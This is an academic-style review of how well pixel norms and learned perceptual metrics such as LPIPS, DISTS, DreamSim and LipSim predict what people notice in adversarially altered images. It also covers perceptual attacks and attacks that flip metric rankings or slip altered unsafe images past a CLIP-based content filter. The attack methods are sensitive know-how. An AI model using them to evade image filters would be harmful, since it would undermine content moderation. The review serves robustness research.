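In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ask whether a small norm is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. It would be necessary if every image that looks like the original were within the norm limit, and sufficient if every image within the limit looked like the original.

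Small rotations and shifts show that an image can look similar to its original even when the L2 distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues measured two slightly moved 32 by 32 pixel images, a dog that a network mistook for a cat and a horse that it mistook for a truck. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each had an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original, a typical change of about 73 grey levels per value.

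To test whether a small distance is enough to make two images look alike to people, the researchers asked 399 participants to choose one of ten labels for small pictures. Some saw unaltered pictures, some saw ordinary adversarial images, and others saw images that were about as close to the originals but designed to mislead people as well as the network. For the L0 test, a member of the team made this last set by editing handwritten digits in a photo editor. For the L2 and L-infinity tests, an algorithm steered this set towards a low structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals, and the ordinary adversarial images towards a high one.

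| Limit | Pictures | Correct, unaltered | Correct, ordinary attack | Correct, designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | Digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is not very surprising, because a few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another. The other two rows are also evidence for SSIM. Both attacks made changes of the same size, yet people made far more mistakes when the algorithm lowered SSIM, so SSIM must capture something that the norm misses.

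But these limits are loose. An L2 of 6 on CIFAR-10 is a typical change of 28 grey levels per value, and an L-infinity of 0.1 is about 25 levels, while most people already notice much weaker noise. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might be sufficient. Any of these norms except L0 becomes sufficient if the limit is low enough, because saving the image removes changes of less than half a grey level. However, a tight limit also excludes shifts, recolourings and other changes that people wouldn't notice.

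The study also measured whether people could still name the object, not whether they saw a change, so a correct answer of "frog" counted as evidence of similarity even if the participant saw heavy noise. At these limits, a small norm did not ensure similarity even by this looser standard.

SSIM also fails in some cases. The moved horse had an SSIM of only 0.36. Swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig gave a picture with an SSIM of 0.95, while adding noise to the original gave only 0.87, even though the noisy picture still showed the same person.

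### How LPIPS compares two images

Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) in 2018. It compares features that a neural network computes from the two images, in four steps:

1. Run both images through the same classifier, such as AlexNet, and keep the features from several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one for each channel. One channel might respond to horizontal edges and another to red patches.
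2. Rescale the list at each position so that its length is 1.
3. Subtract one image's rescaled features from the other's, square the differences and multiply each by a weight for its channel.
4. Add up the channels, average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(a,b) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{i=1}^{N_l} \sum_c w_{lc}\,\big(\hat f_{lic}(a) - \hat f_{lic}(b)\big)^2$$

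where $\hat f_{lic}$ is the rescaled feature in layer $l$, position $i$ and channel $c$, $w_{lc}$ is the weight and $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives a simpler version with one weight for each layer.

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, with features of 3 and 4 for the original image. Dividing these by their length, 5, rescales them to 0.6 and 0.8. If an altered image has features of 4 and 3, they become 0.8 and 0.6. Each channel differs by 0.2, so with weights of 1 the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. An altered image with features of 6 and 8 would be at a distance of zero, because rescaling keeps only the ratio between channels.

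The weights come from human answers in the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset, which *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes as a two-choice task. People saw a small reference patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy that looked closer to the reference. Training adjusts the weights so that the copy people chose tends to get the smaller distance. In the standard version, the classifier stays fixed. These answers show which of two changes looks bigger, but not whether people would have noticed either one.

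An LPIPS value also depends on the version. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, leave out the learned weights and take the square root of the total, which turns the 0.08 above into 0.28. They found that distances from AlexNet tended to be about twice those from ResNet-50. *LeapFactual* (2025) uses a third network, SqueezeNet. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that images generally look similar below 0.2 and clearly different above 0.3, but one pair of cut-offs can't be right for all these versions.

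### DISTS and DreamSim

Keyan Ding and colleagues published deep image structure and texture similarity (DISTS) in 2020. It also uses a network's features, but compares them much as SSIM compares pixels. For each channel, it compares the two images' average feature values over the whole picture, which reflect texture, and measures the correlation between their features, which reflects structure. Two photographs of the same lawn can therefore count as similar even though the blades of grass don't line up. This is closer to how people judge texture than a pixel-by-pixel comparison is, but a careful viewer could still tell the two photographs apart.

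DreamSim (2023) measures a broader kind of similarity. According to *CLPIPS* (2026), it was trained on human judgements of synthetic images and does better than LPIPS in some settings where a picture's meaning matters. Those judgements are linked to NIGHTS, which *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) describes as two-choice judgements of images that a diffusion model generated and varied in several ways. A measure trained on such pairs should be good at judging whether two pictures have a similar layout or subject, but it has less basis for predicting whether people can see a few grey levels of noise.

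### Ratings of six attacks

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) compared fifteen existing image metrics and three L-p norms with human ratings. They altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks, including FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, each at five strengths. In a laboratory, eighteen people saw the 360 altered images beside their originals and rated each from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

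The rank correlation below is 1 if a measure puts the images in the same order as the average ratings. The linear correlation compares the ratings with the measure's values after fitting a curve. MAD (most apparent distortion) estimates the visibility of faint distortions and uses a different calculation for obvious ones.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 |
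| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that L-p norms are unsuitable and that image metrics are a solid alternative. Their figures support this for L-infinity but not for L2, which had a higher rank correlation than 13 of the 15 metrics, including SSIM. L2 tied with PSNR because the two rank images of the same size identically, so their linear correlations can differ only because the fitted curve suited one scale better than the other.

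All six attacks add something like noise, and their strengths ranged from invisible to very annoying, so nearly any measure of total noise should do well. L-infinity probably did badly because it depends on a single pixel value, which reveals little about the other 268,202 values in a 299-by-299 colour picture. High correlations over such a wide range also don't show that a measure can find the point where people begin to notice a change.

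### Turning up a change until it is just visible

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, directly measured the point at which people notice an alteration. Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen an alteration until they could just notice it. Each picture had ten kinds of alteration. Eight changed a chosen set of pixel values by equal amounts, and two followed the perturbations from FGSM and its iterative version, projected gradient descent (PGD). Sixty-eight people took part online, and the analysis kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

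If a norm matched human perception, all the just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same norm, but their norms differed widely. For the panda, the median L1 norm was 1,068,581 with the FGSM pattern and 8,928 when the change affected 96 scattered pixels, a ratio of about 120.

One comparison rules out every L-p norm with $p$ above zero as a predictor of what people notice. If $s$ pixel values each change by $a$ grey levels, the norm is $a\,s^{1/p}$. If the norm determined visibility, two alterations with the same $s$ would become visible at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat picture in two ways. People noticed the change at a median of 62 levels when the altered pixels were scattered over the picture, but at 37 when they were around the eyes.

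SSIM, a network distance and earth mover's distance all failed the same test of equality. Earth mover's distance here measures how far one picture's grey levels would have to move to match the other's. Sen and colleagues found that the L-p norm with $p$ = 3, which adds the cubes of the absolute changes and takes the cube root, came closest. Two of their results for the cat help show why. People noticed a change to an 8 by 12 rectangle at a median of 35 levels and a change to a 101 by 101 square at a median of 12.

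| Norm | Small rectangle | Large square | Larger value divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36.4 |
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

People can detect a weaker change if it covers more of the picture. L-infinity does not account for area, while L1 and L2 give it too much weight. The 3-norm lies between L2 and L-infinity, and it comes closest to giving the same value to a strong change over a small area and a weak change over a large area when the two are equally easy to notice.

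The ranking is less reliable than this example suggests. For each measure, Sen and colleagues divided the distance between every just-noticeable image and its original by the distance between the original and an entirely black image, then calculated the standard deviation. They treated a smaller standard deviation as a better fit, which favors measures that produce small numbers. Suppose a measure puts two just-noticeable images at 1% and 5% of the distance to black, for a standard deviation of 2%. Squaring the measure gives 0.01% and 0.25%, for a standard deviation of 0.12%. The squared version would score almost 17 times better, although it ranks all images in the same order and its two values differ 25-fold instead of fivefold. Dividing the standard deviation by the measure's average for just-noticeable images would avoid this problem.

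The amount of change doesn't always predict visibility either. People noticed a brighter or darker square in the middle of the panda at a median of 6 levels, but needed 9.5 when the change covered the whole picture. Every L-p norm with a finite $p$ above zero predicts that people would notice the whole-picture change at a lower level than the square, and L-infinity predicts no difference. The square has a visible boundary, much like the line in the sky that JND maps miss.

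### Comparing attacks of different kinds

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS predicts what people notice across very different attacks. They used attacks that limit the L2 or L-infinity distance, one that alters JPEG coefficients, one that bends the image slightly, one that recolours it, and two that they designed around LPIPS. They ran each attack at small, medium and large settings.

Online workers saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other picture for a second. They then said whether the two were the same or different, giving about 14,000 answers for 2,800 pairs. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so false alarms had little effect on the results.

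The average LPIPS of the attacks, computed with an ordinary AlexNet, correlated ($r$ = 0.94) with the share of pairs that people called different. ResNet-50 did slightly worse. Even networks with random initial weights gave a better correlation than L2. L-p distances also varied widely between kinds of attack, while attacks that were about equally visible had fairly similar LPIPS values. This is the best evidence for using LPIPS to compare, say, a recoloured picture with a noisy one.

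The correlation compares averages over whole sets of images, so it isn't evidence that LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change in a particular picture. For example, three attack settings might have average distances of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and people might notice the changes 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. These averages correlate perfectly. But if distance and visibility vary independently among the images within each setting, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 10 percentage points, the correlation across single images is only about 0.54.

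An LPIPS limit alone doesn't determine how often people notice an attack's changes. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed the changes in 9% of images from one of the two attacks designed around LPIPS and 27% from the other. At a limit of 1, the figures were 25% and 45%. Part of this gap may arise because one attack stayed further below the limit, so the results don't prove that changes of equal LPIPS distance looked different.

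### Do the studies really disagree?

Sen and colleagues concluded that a deep-network distance doesn't fit human perception, but a year later Laidlaw and colleagues reported that one correlated with human perception at 0.94. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups computed different distances. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception v3, without rescaling the features. They also built their FGSM and PGD patterns to fool Inception v3, so those patterns had a large effect on that layer. For the macaw image, the median distance at the human threshold was 13.6 with PGD and 1.8 with scattered red dots. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS, which rescales features from several layers, and computed it with AlexNet, which was not the network under attack. The failure of the first distance is therefore little evidence against the second.

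The studies also used different distortions. Sen and colleagues mostly used dots and rectangles chosen to separate one norm from another. The attacks in the other two studies mostly spread their changes over the picture, as real attacks usually do. Comparing only such attacks favours L2, because they differ mainly in strength. A collection that includes recolouring and bending exposes L2's weaknesses but may never test whether LPIPS detects a small bright patch.

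Participants also did different tasks across studies. In the arrow-key experiment, each press apparently replaced the picture at once, so a local change could attract attention by appearing suddenly. A blank screen between the pictures hides that cue. Side-by-side ratings, as in the study by Fezza and colleagues, give viewers time to search, but they also measure annoyance, which can keep rising after everyone has noticed the change.

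The standard used to judge a distance measure may matter most. Sen and colleagues tested whether a measure had the same distribution of values at every threshold. With enough participants, an imperfect measure will fail that test even if it is useful for ranking images. A high correlation is easier to achieve, because a measure could rank most attacks correctly and still need a different cut-off for each picture. SSIM's correlation of 0.939 is therefore compatible with its failed test of equality.

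No published study appears to have run LPIPS on the just-noticeable images from the arrow-key experiment, although its data are public. Running it would show whether LPIPS gives similar values for a panda, a macaw and a cat at the point where each begins to look different. Laidlaw and colleagues also made their participants' answers public, so distance could be correlated with the percentage of people who noticed a difference in each pair. Those percentages would be rough, because each pair has only about five answers.

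### The case for L-p norms

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls norms "convenient to implement and to study mathematically". An L-infinity limit is the easiest to apply, because a program can bring a pixel back within it by clipping one number. Bringing an image back within an LPIPS limit requires repeated calculations through a network and usually gives only an approximate answer.

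Norms also allow proofs, such as the earlier one that no perturbation shorter than 2 could change the two-input classifier's label. Certified classifiers extend such proofs to real images. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* uses the simplicity of L1 to build short image codes that show whether two images are within a set distance of each other. Similar guarantees are much harder to obtain when the distance comes from a deep network.

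Norms also make results easier to compare. A limit of 8/255 means the same thing in every paper that states its pixel scale, while an LPIPS limit also depends on the network, the weights and whether the program took a square root. Norms therefore remain a common measure, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) is a recent example of research on L1 attacks.

These advantages don't require a norm to match perception. A researcher can prove that a model gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of 0.5 without claiming that people can't see such changes. The correct label only has to stay the same within the limit, and some norms ensure this better than others. Goodfellow gives the example of a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 that are 3.21 apart in L2. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 would leave it readable but produce a larger L2 distance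 of 8.4. L-infinity handles this case better because the 7 and the 9 differ by almost the full range at some pixel.

Some researchers wrongly treat a limit on pixel norms as evidence that a change is invisible. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. About a fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

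Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that a norm treats all pixels alike, although edges and important regions matter more to people. He also thinks a vision system should withstand visible changes such as rotation, blur and shadow, because often nobody is checking the images. On this view, improving the perceptual metric would address the wrong problem. A norm-based guarantee would still be true, but it would cover only a small share of the ways a picture can change while still showing the same thing. Sharif and colleagues similarly note that the best defences against norm-limited attacks failed against small rotations and shifts.

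### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The rankings above date from 2019 and 2020, before DreamSim and before attackers began to use diffusion models, which can redraw parts of a picture. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested three diffusion-based attacks and three that change colours. Its 346 participants, who had all passed a colour-blindness test, rated single pictures for how modified they looked, giving more than 34,000 ratings in total. None of the six attacks counted as imperceptible, which required an average rating within 0.2 of the average for real photographs.

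Fazlija and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard perceptual metrics don't necessarily agree with human perception, and they criticise studies of such attacks that rely on computed scores alone. Their own ratings don't test Laidlaw and colleagues' LPIPS result, because participants judged whether a picture looked modified, not how much it differed from the original, which they never saw beside it. An attack that turns a beige wall blue may produce a large distance from the original and still look perfectly natural, while a small smear on a face can look unnatural even though the distance is small. Fazlija and colleagues also found that GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks, so they suggest using a multimodal model as a first screen before testing with people.

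The metrics also disagree with one another. *Anti-I2V* (2026) adds perturbations to photographs so that video generators can't animate them, and compares six methods. Its own method ranked third by LPIPS, fifth by PSNR and last by SSIM. The paper argues that PSNR and SSIM penalise its colour changes more than people would. That is plausible, since people notice some colour changes more easily than others, but the comparison includes no human ratings, so it can't show which of the three rankings is closest to what people notice.

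*CLPIPS* retrains LPIPS on human rankings of generated images, because existing metrics still don't fully match human judgements that depend on the task or the user. Its images aren't adversarial, but researchers could adapt the approach to attacks by measuring the thresholds at which people notice the kinds of change their attack makes, then fitting the metric to those thresholds.

The table shows the evidence for each measure. The last column covers only studies of adversarial or similarly altered images. Correlations from different studies aren't directly comparable.

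| Measure | What it captures | Known failure | Best human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of changed pixels | Ignores how much each one changes | Rank correlation of 0.915 (Fezza and colleagues) |
| L2 and PSNR | Total squared change | Very large for a tiny shift; can't distinguish grain from even brightening | Rank correlation of 0.958 for six noise-like attacks (Fezza and colleagues) |
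| L-infinity | Largest single change | Ignores how much of the picture changes | Rank correlation of 0.645 (Fezza and colleagues) |
| 3-norm | Total change, with extra weight on large changes | Ignores position, such as whether a change is near the eyes | Closest fit to thresholds among the measures tested, by a questionable score (Sen and colleagues) |
| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure | Low for small shifts; high for a swapped face | Rank correlation of 0.939 (Fezza and colleagues) |
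| MAD | Visibility of faint distortions and appearance of strong ones | No human test on recoloured or bent adversarial images | Rank correlation of 0.973 (Fezza and colleagues) |
| LPIPS | Differences in a network's features at several layers | Values depend on the network and version; unproven for single images | Correlation of 0.94 across attack averages (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
| DISTS | Texture and structure in a network's features | Tolerates rearranged texture that a careful viewer could spot | None found |
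| DreamSim | Similarity of layout and content | Not designed to detect faint noise | None found |

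## What happens when a perceptual metric sets the limit on the perturbation?

If LPIPS predicts what people notice better than an L-p norm does, an attacker can limit the perturbation by its LPIPS distance instead. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in 2020, both to fool classifiers and to train more resistant ones. An LPIPS limit can cover recoloured and warped pictures as well as noisy ones. But LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker can also exploit it by finding changes that it underrates.

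### The neural perceptual threat model

A threat model states which changes an attacker may make. Laidlaw and colleagues would ideally allow every change that people can't see and forbid the rest. Since nobody can compute exactly how different two images look to people, they substitute LPIPS, in the version without learned weights. For an original $x$ with correct label $y$, an altered image $\tilde{x}$ counts as adversarial if

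$$f(\tilde{x}) \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\phi$ lists the rescaled features from all layers of a network. They call this the neural perceptual threat model. The network that computes $\phi$ can be the classifier under attack or a separate one, such as AlexNet. The same $\epsilon$ applies to every picture, although Laidlaw and colleagues accept that the human threshold may differ between pictures.

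One of their two attacks, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), looks for the step that raises the loss most for a given LPIPS distance. For a small step $\delta$, the features move by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ the permitted distance, the attack solves

$$\max_\delta\; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta$$

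and the best step points along $(J^\top J)^{-1} g$.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the loss gradient is (3, 4), and the metric responds four times as strongly to the first pixel as to the second. With $\eta = 1$, the largest step allowed along the plain gradient is (0.24, 0.32), which raises the loss by 1.98. The PPGD step is (0.05, 0.98), which raises the loss by 4.07 at the same distance. Nearly all of the change goes into the second pixel, where the metric is less sensitive. This is what an attacker wants if people are also insensitive there, as they often are in dense texture. If the metric is insensitive there by mistake, the same step produces a visible change.

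The other attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the strict limit with a cost:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; L(\tilde{x}) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big)$$

Here $L$ is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The penalty is zero for distances up to the limit and rises with distance beyond it. The attack tries different values of $\lambda$ until it finds an image within the limit that fools the classifier.

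### Training against perceptual attacks

Adversarial training trains a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) generates these images with a faster form of LPA that skips the search for $\lambda$ and the final correction. Some of the images therefore exceed the limit, but this matters less in training than in a test.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared PAT with ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "All five" column gives the share of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly under all five attacks in the columns before it. PAT used none of these attacks in training. A normally trained classifier, which is not in the table, correctly labelled 89.1% of unaltered pictures, but only 2.4% of recoloured ones and none under the other attacks.

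| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Against L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

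Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) outperforms L2 training almost entirely on attacks that bend or recolour the image. On L2 and JPEG attacks, the L2-trained classifier is as good or slightly better. Compared with normal training, PAT lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13 to 17 percentage points, and L2 training lowered it by a similar amount, 14 points.

On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures varied more. PAT with AlexNet features raised accuracy under all four attacks tested there to 27.8%, from 4.0% with L2 training, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 85.0% to 71.6%. PAT with the classifier's own features reached 21.9% under attack and 82.4% on unaltered pictures. Training directly on the strongest of the four attacks for each picture gave similar results, 21.4% and 84.0%, but took four times as long.

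The five attacks were unseen in training but still related to it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every picture vulnerable to the L2 or bending attack was also vulnerable to LPA. PAT therefore generalises to attacks that mostly fall within its own LPIPS limit. The threat model excludes visible patches by design.

A more serious weakness appears in the LPA column, where the best PAT classifier labelled only 2.4% of pictures correctly on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10 when LPA searched the LPIPS region thoroughly. PAT made the classifiers much more resistant to the simpler attacks, but it did not make them robust under the threat model it was designed for.

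In 2022 Sihui Dai and colleagues combined PAT with a penalty on how much a classifier's features vary under attack, and reported better results on unforeseen attacks. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaced LPIPS with a more robust version in both perceptual attacks and reported that the attacks became stronger, but left training classifiers with the new metric to future work.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad limit

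Tests of a perceptual metric use a fixed collection of altered images that weren't selected to expose the metric's mistakes. If a metric badly misjudges one change in a million, a test on 3,000 random changes has about a 0.3% chance of including such a mistake. An attack that follows the metric's gradient can search for one directly.

If a perceptual metric gives a small distance to images that people see as different, an attack can make visible changes and stay within the limit. The metric can also give a large distance to images that look the same, in which case somebody can get a copied or banned picture past a filter that relies on it.

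Rescaling in LPIPS gives a simple example of the first error. In the two-channel layer from the previous section, features of 3 and 4 had a distance of zero from features of 6 and 8. If doubling the contrast of a patch doubled every feature, that layer would not detect the change, although people would. Other layers in a real network may detect it, but an attack can adjust many thousands of pixel values to search for changes that no layer detects.

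Metrics that reduce a picture to one short list of numbers, called an embedding, are inevitably insensitive to some changes. If a picture has 150,528 values and its embedding has 1,000, tiny changes to the picture in at least 149,528 independent directions leave the embedding unchanged, to a first approximation. The metric is a safe limit only if people are also insensitive to changes in those directions.

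*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the opposite error in DreamSim. A perturbation too faint to see can make the DreamSim distance between a picture and its altered copy as large as the distance between the original and a picture of something else.

### How easily a ranking flips

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured how often faint changes reverse a metric's ranking of two images. They took 36,344 examples from the two-choice data behind LPIPS, each with a reference patch and two distorted copies, and kept the 12,227 on which all the raters agreed. They then perturbed the copy that the metric scored as closer to the reference until the metric scored it as the more distant one.

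The table covers only the examples on which the metric originally agreed with people. In grey levels, the limits are about 6.4 for FGSM and 3.8 for PGD, its repeated version. The one-pixel attack needs only the metric's output. WaDIQaM-FR is another metric based on a neural network.

| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Flipped by FGSM | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
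| L2 | 80% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 90% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people more often than L2 did, but PGD overturned its judgements about three times as often as L2's. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since DISTS was nearly as accurate as LPIPS and slightly more robust to PGD than L2.

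Ghildyal and Liu assume that people's choices would not change, because they themselves could not see the perturbations. This is plausible for PGD, whose successful perturbations of AlexNet-based LPIPS had a typical size of 1.3 grey levels per value. It is less certain for the one-pixel attack. Their example has a typical error of 1.38 grey levels over a 64 by 64 patch, so the one altered pixel changed by about 88 levels per channel, which people might well see on a smooth background.

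Whether a ranking flips also depends on how close the two copies were initially. With 256 by 256 pictures, PGD flipped 6.1% of L2's correct rankings on one additional dataset and 99.5% on another. The L2 formula was the same for both, and no perturbation can change an L2 distance by more than the perturbation's own L2 length. Ghildyal and Liu had selected clear-cut pairs in the first dataset but not in the second. Flip rates are therefore useful for comparing metrics on the same pairs, but they don't measure a metric's general reliability.

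An attacker may not know which metric a filter uses. Ghildyal and Liu warped pictures slightly to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, kept 2,726 cases in which the attack succeeded and the change seemed invisible, and tested them on other metrics. The warped pictures flipped 6% of the correct rankings for both DISTS and LPIPS with VGG. Adding 20 PGD steps raised these rates to 33% and 43%, compared with 12% for L2. Since these cases had already fooled LPIPS with AlexNet, an attacker who started with random pictures would probably succeed less often.

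These experiments mostly make the metric assign large distances to similar images, which is a problem for filters. A perceptual limit on an attack is more vulnerable to the reverse, when the metric assigns small distances to dissimilar images. Ghildyal and Liu also tested this direction by perturbing the less similar of two copies until LPIPS ranked it as closer, and succeeded in 60% of the cases where LPIPS had originally matched human judgments. Small changes can therefore lower an LPIPS distance as well as raise it. But the distance only had to fall below that of the other copy, so the result doesn't show that an attack can make an obvious change and keep the distance near zero.

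### What a certificate on a metric proves

*R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to the metric itself. It adjusts the weight LPIPS gives each channel and leaves the underlying AlexNet unchanged. This can reduce the influence of channels that are easy to manipulate, but it can't add features that AlexNet doesn't compute. It also doesn't guarantee robustness against a stronger attack.

LipSim does offer a guarantee. Ghazanfari and colleagues build it from layers that never move two outputs further apart than their inputs, a property called 1-Lipschitz. They train this network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet, then fine-tune it on human two-choice judgements. Each embedding $f(x)$ has length 1, and the distance $d$ between two pictures is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It follows that

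$$|d(x_1, x_2) - d(x_1 + \delta, x_2)| \le \|\delta\|_2$$

so a perturbation can't change the distance by more than its own L2 length.

In the two-choice task, with reference $x$ and copies $x_0$ and $x_1$, the ranking can't flip unless the perturbation of the reference is longer than

$$R = \frac{|d(x, x_0) - d(x, x_1)|}{\|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2}$$

Suppose the distances are 0.30 and 0.42, and the copies' embeddings are 0.5 apart. The certified radius is then 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24, an improvement on the 0.06 that an older, more general bound would give. But on the 0 to 1 scale, an L2 of 0.24 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture is about a sixth of a grey level per value, which rounding would remove. At one grey level per value, the L2 is 1.52, and the guarantee barely constrains the distance itself, which can only range from 0 to 2.

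More importantly, the certificate proves that a small pixel change causes at most a small change in the metric, but not that images at a small metric distance look alike. A useless metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy the first formula. Only tests with people can show which distances are visible, and those tests need to include images that an attack has optimised against the metric.

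### Metrics from robust CLIP models

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* starts from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder, $\phi$, to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta)\|_2^2$$

with $\epsilon$ at 4 grey levels. In other words, the new embedding of an attacked picture should match the old embedding, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, of the clean one. A second version instead trains the encoder to assign attacked pictures to the right ImageNet class. The metric is the angle between two embeddings.

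The next table shows how often each metric agrees with people's two-choice answers, in per cent, before and during an attack that changes the reference picture by at most 4 grey levels. NIGHTS contains generated pictures that differ in things like pose, layout and the number of objects. BAPPS, the dataset behind LPIPS, contains patches with blur, noise and similar distortions. The LipSim row shows the version that is most robust on NIGHTS.

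| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP, matched embeddings | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP, trained on classes | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| Robust CLIP, matched embeddings, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

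Robust training raised the metrics' agreement with people on both datasets, although it usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The paper suggests that the training suppresses features that mean little to people. On NIGHTS, the robust metrics resist the attack far better than LipSim and R-LPIPS.

The BAPPS results are much less reassuring. Under attack, even the best robust metric in the table gave the right answer only 30.2% of the time, while random guessing would score about 50%. BAPPS is also closer than the other dataset to the problem of visible noise, because its distortions change an image's quality more than its content.

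This kind of robustness also conflicts with measuring visibility. The training penalises any response to a perturbation of up to 4 grey levels, but Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted most bird pictures perturbed by that amount. A metric that succeeded completely in training would give those pictures a distance of zero, so using it to limit an attack would allow noise that people can see.

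A content filter's metric should ignore faint noise. The same paper tested a detector of sexual images that gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbour in a reference set. The attacker, who knew the metric but not the reference set, changed unsafe pictures by up to 8 grey levels to try to make them pass as safe. The detector caught 4.2% of the unsafe pictures with ordinary CLIP, 5.4% with DreamSim, 26.2% with LipSim, 35.2% with R-LPIPS and 75.0% with robust CLIP with matched embeddings. Without an attack, it caught 92.2% with robust CLIP, slightly more than with ordinary CLIP.

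### Asking people during the search

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, avoid the metric by letting a person steer the attack. They use an evolution strategy, a search that improves a population of candidates over many rounds. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It draws a few altered images at random from a bell-shaped distribution over possible changes.
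2. It runs the classifier on them and hides any image that still gets the original label.
3. It shows the rest beside the original, and the person picks those that look closest to it.
4. It moves the centre of the distribution towards the chosen images and adjusts its shape to favour similar changes in the next round.

People find it hard to put a number on how different two images look, and the search doesn't require one. It needs only labels from the classifier, so it works as a black-box attack.

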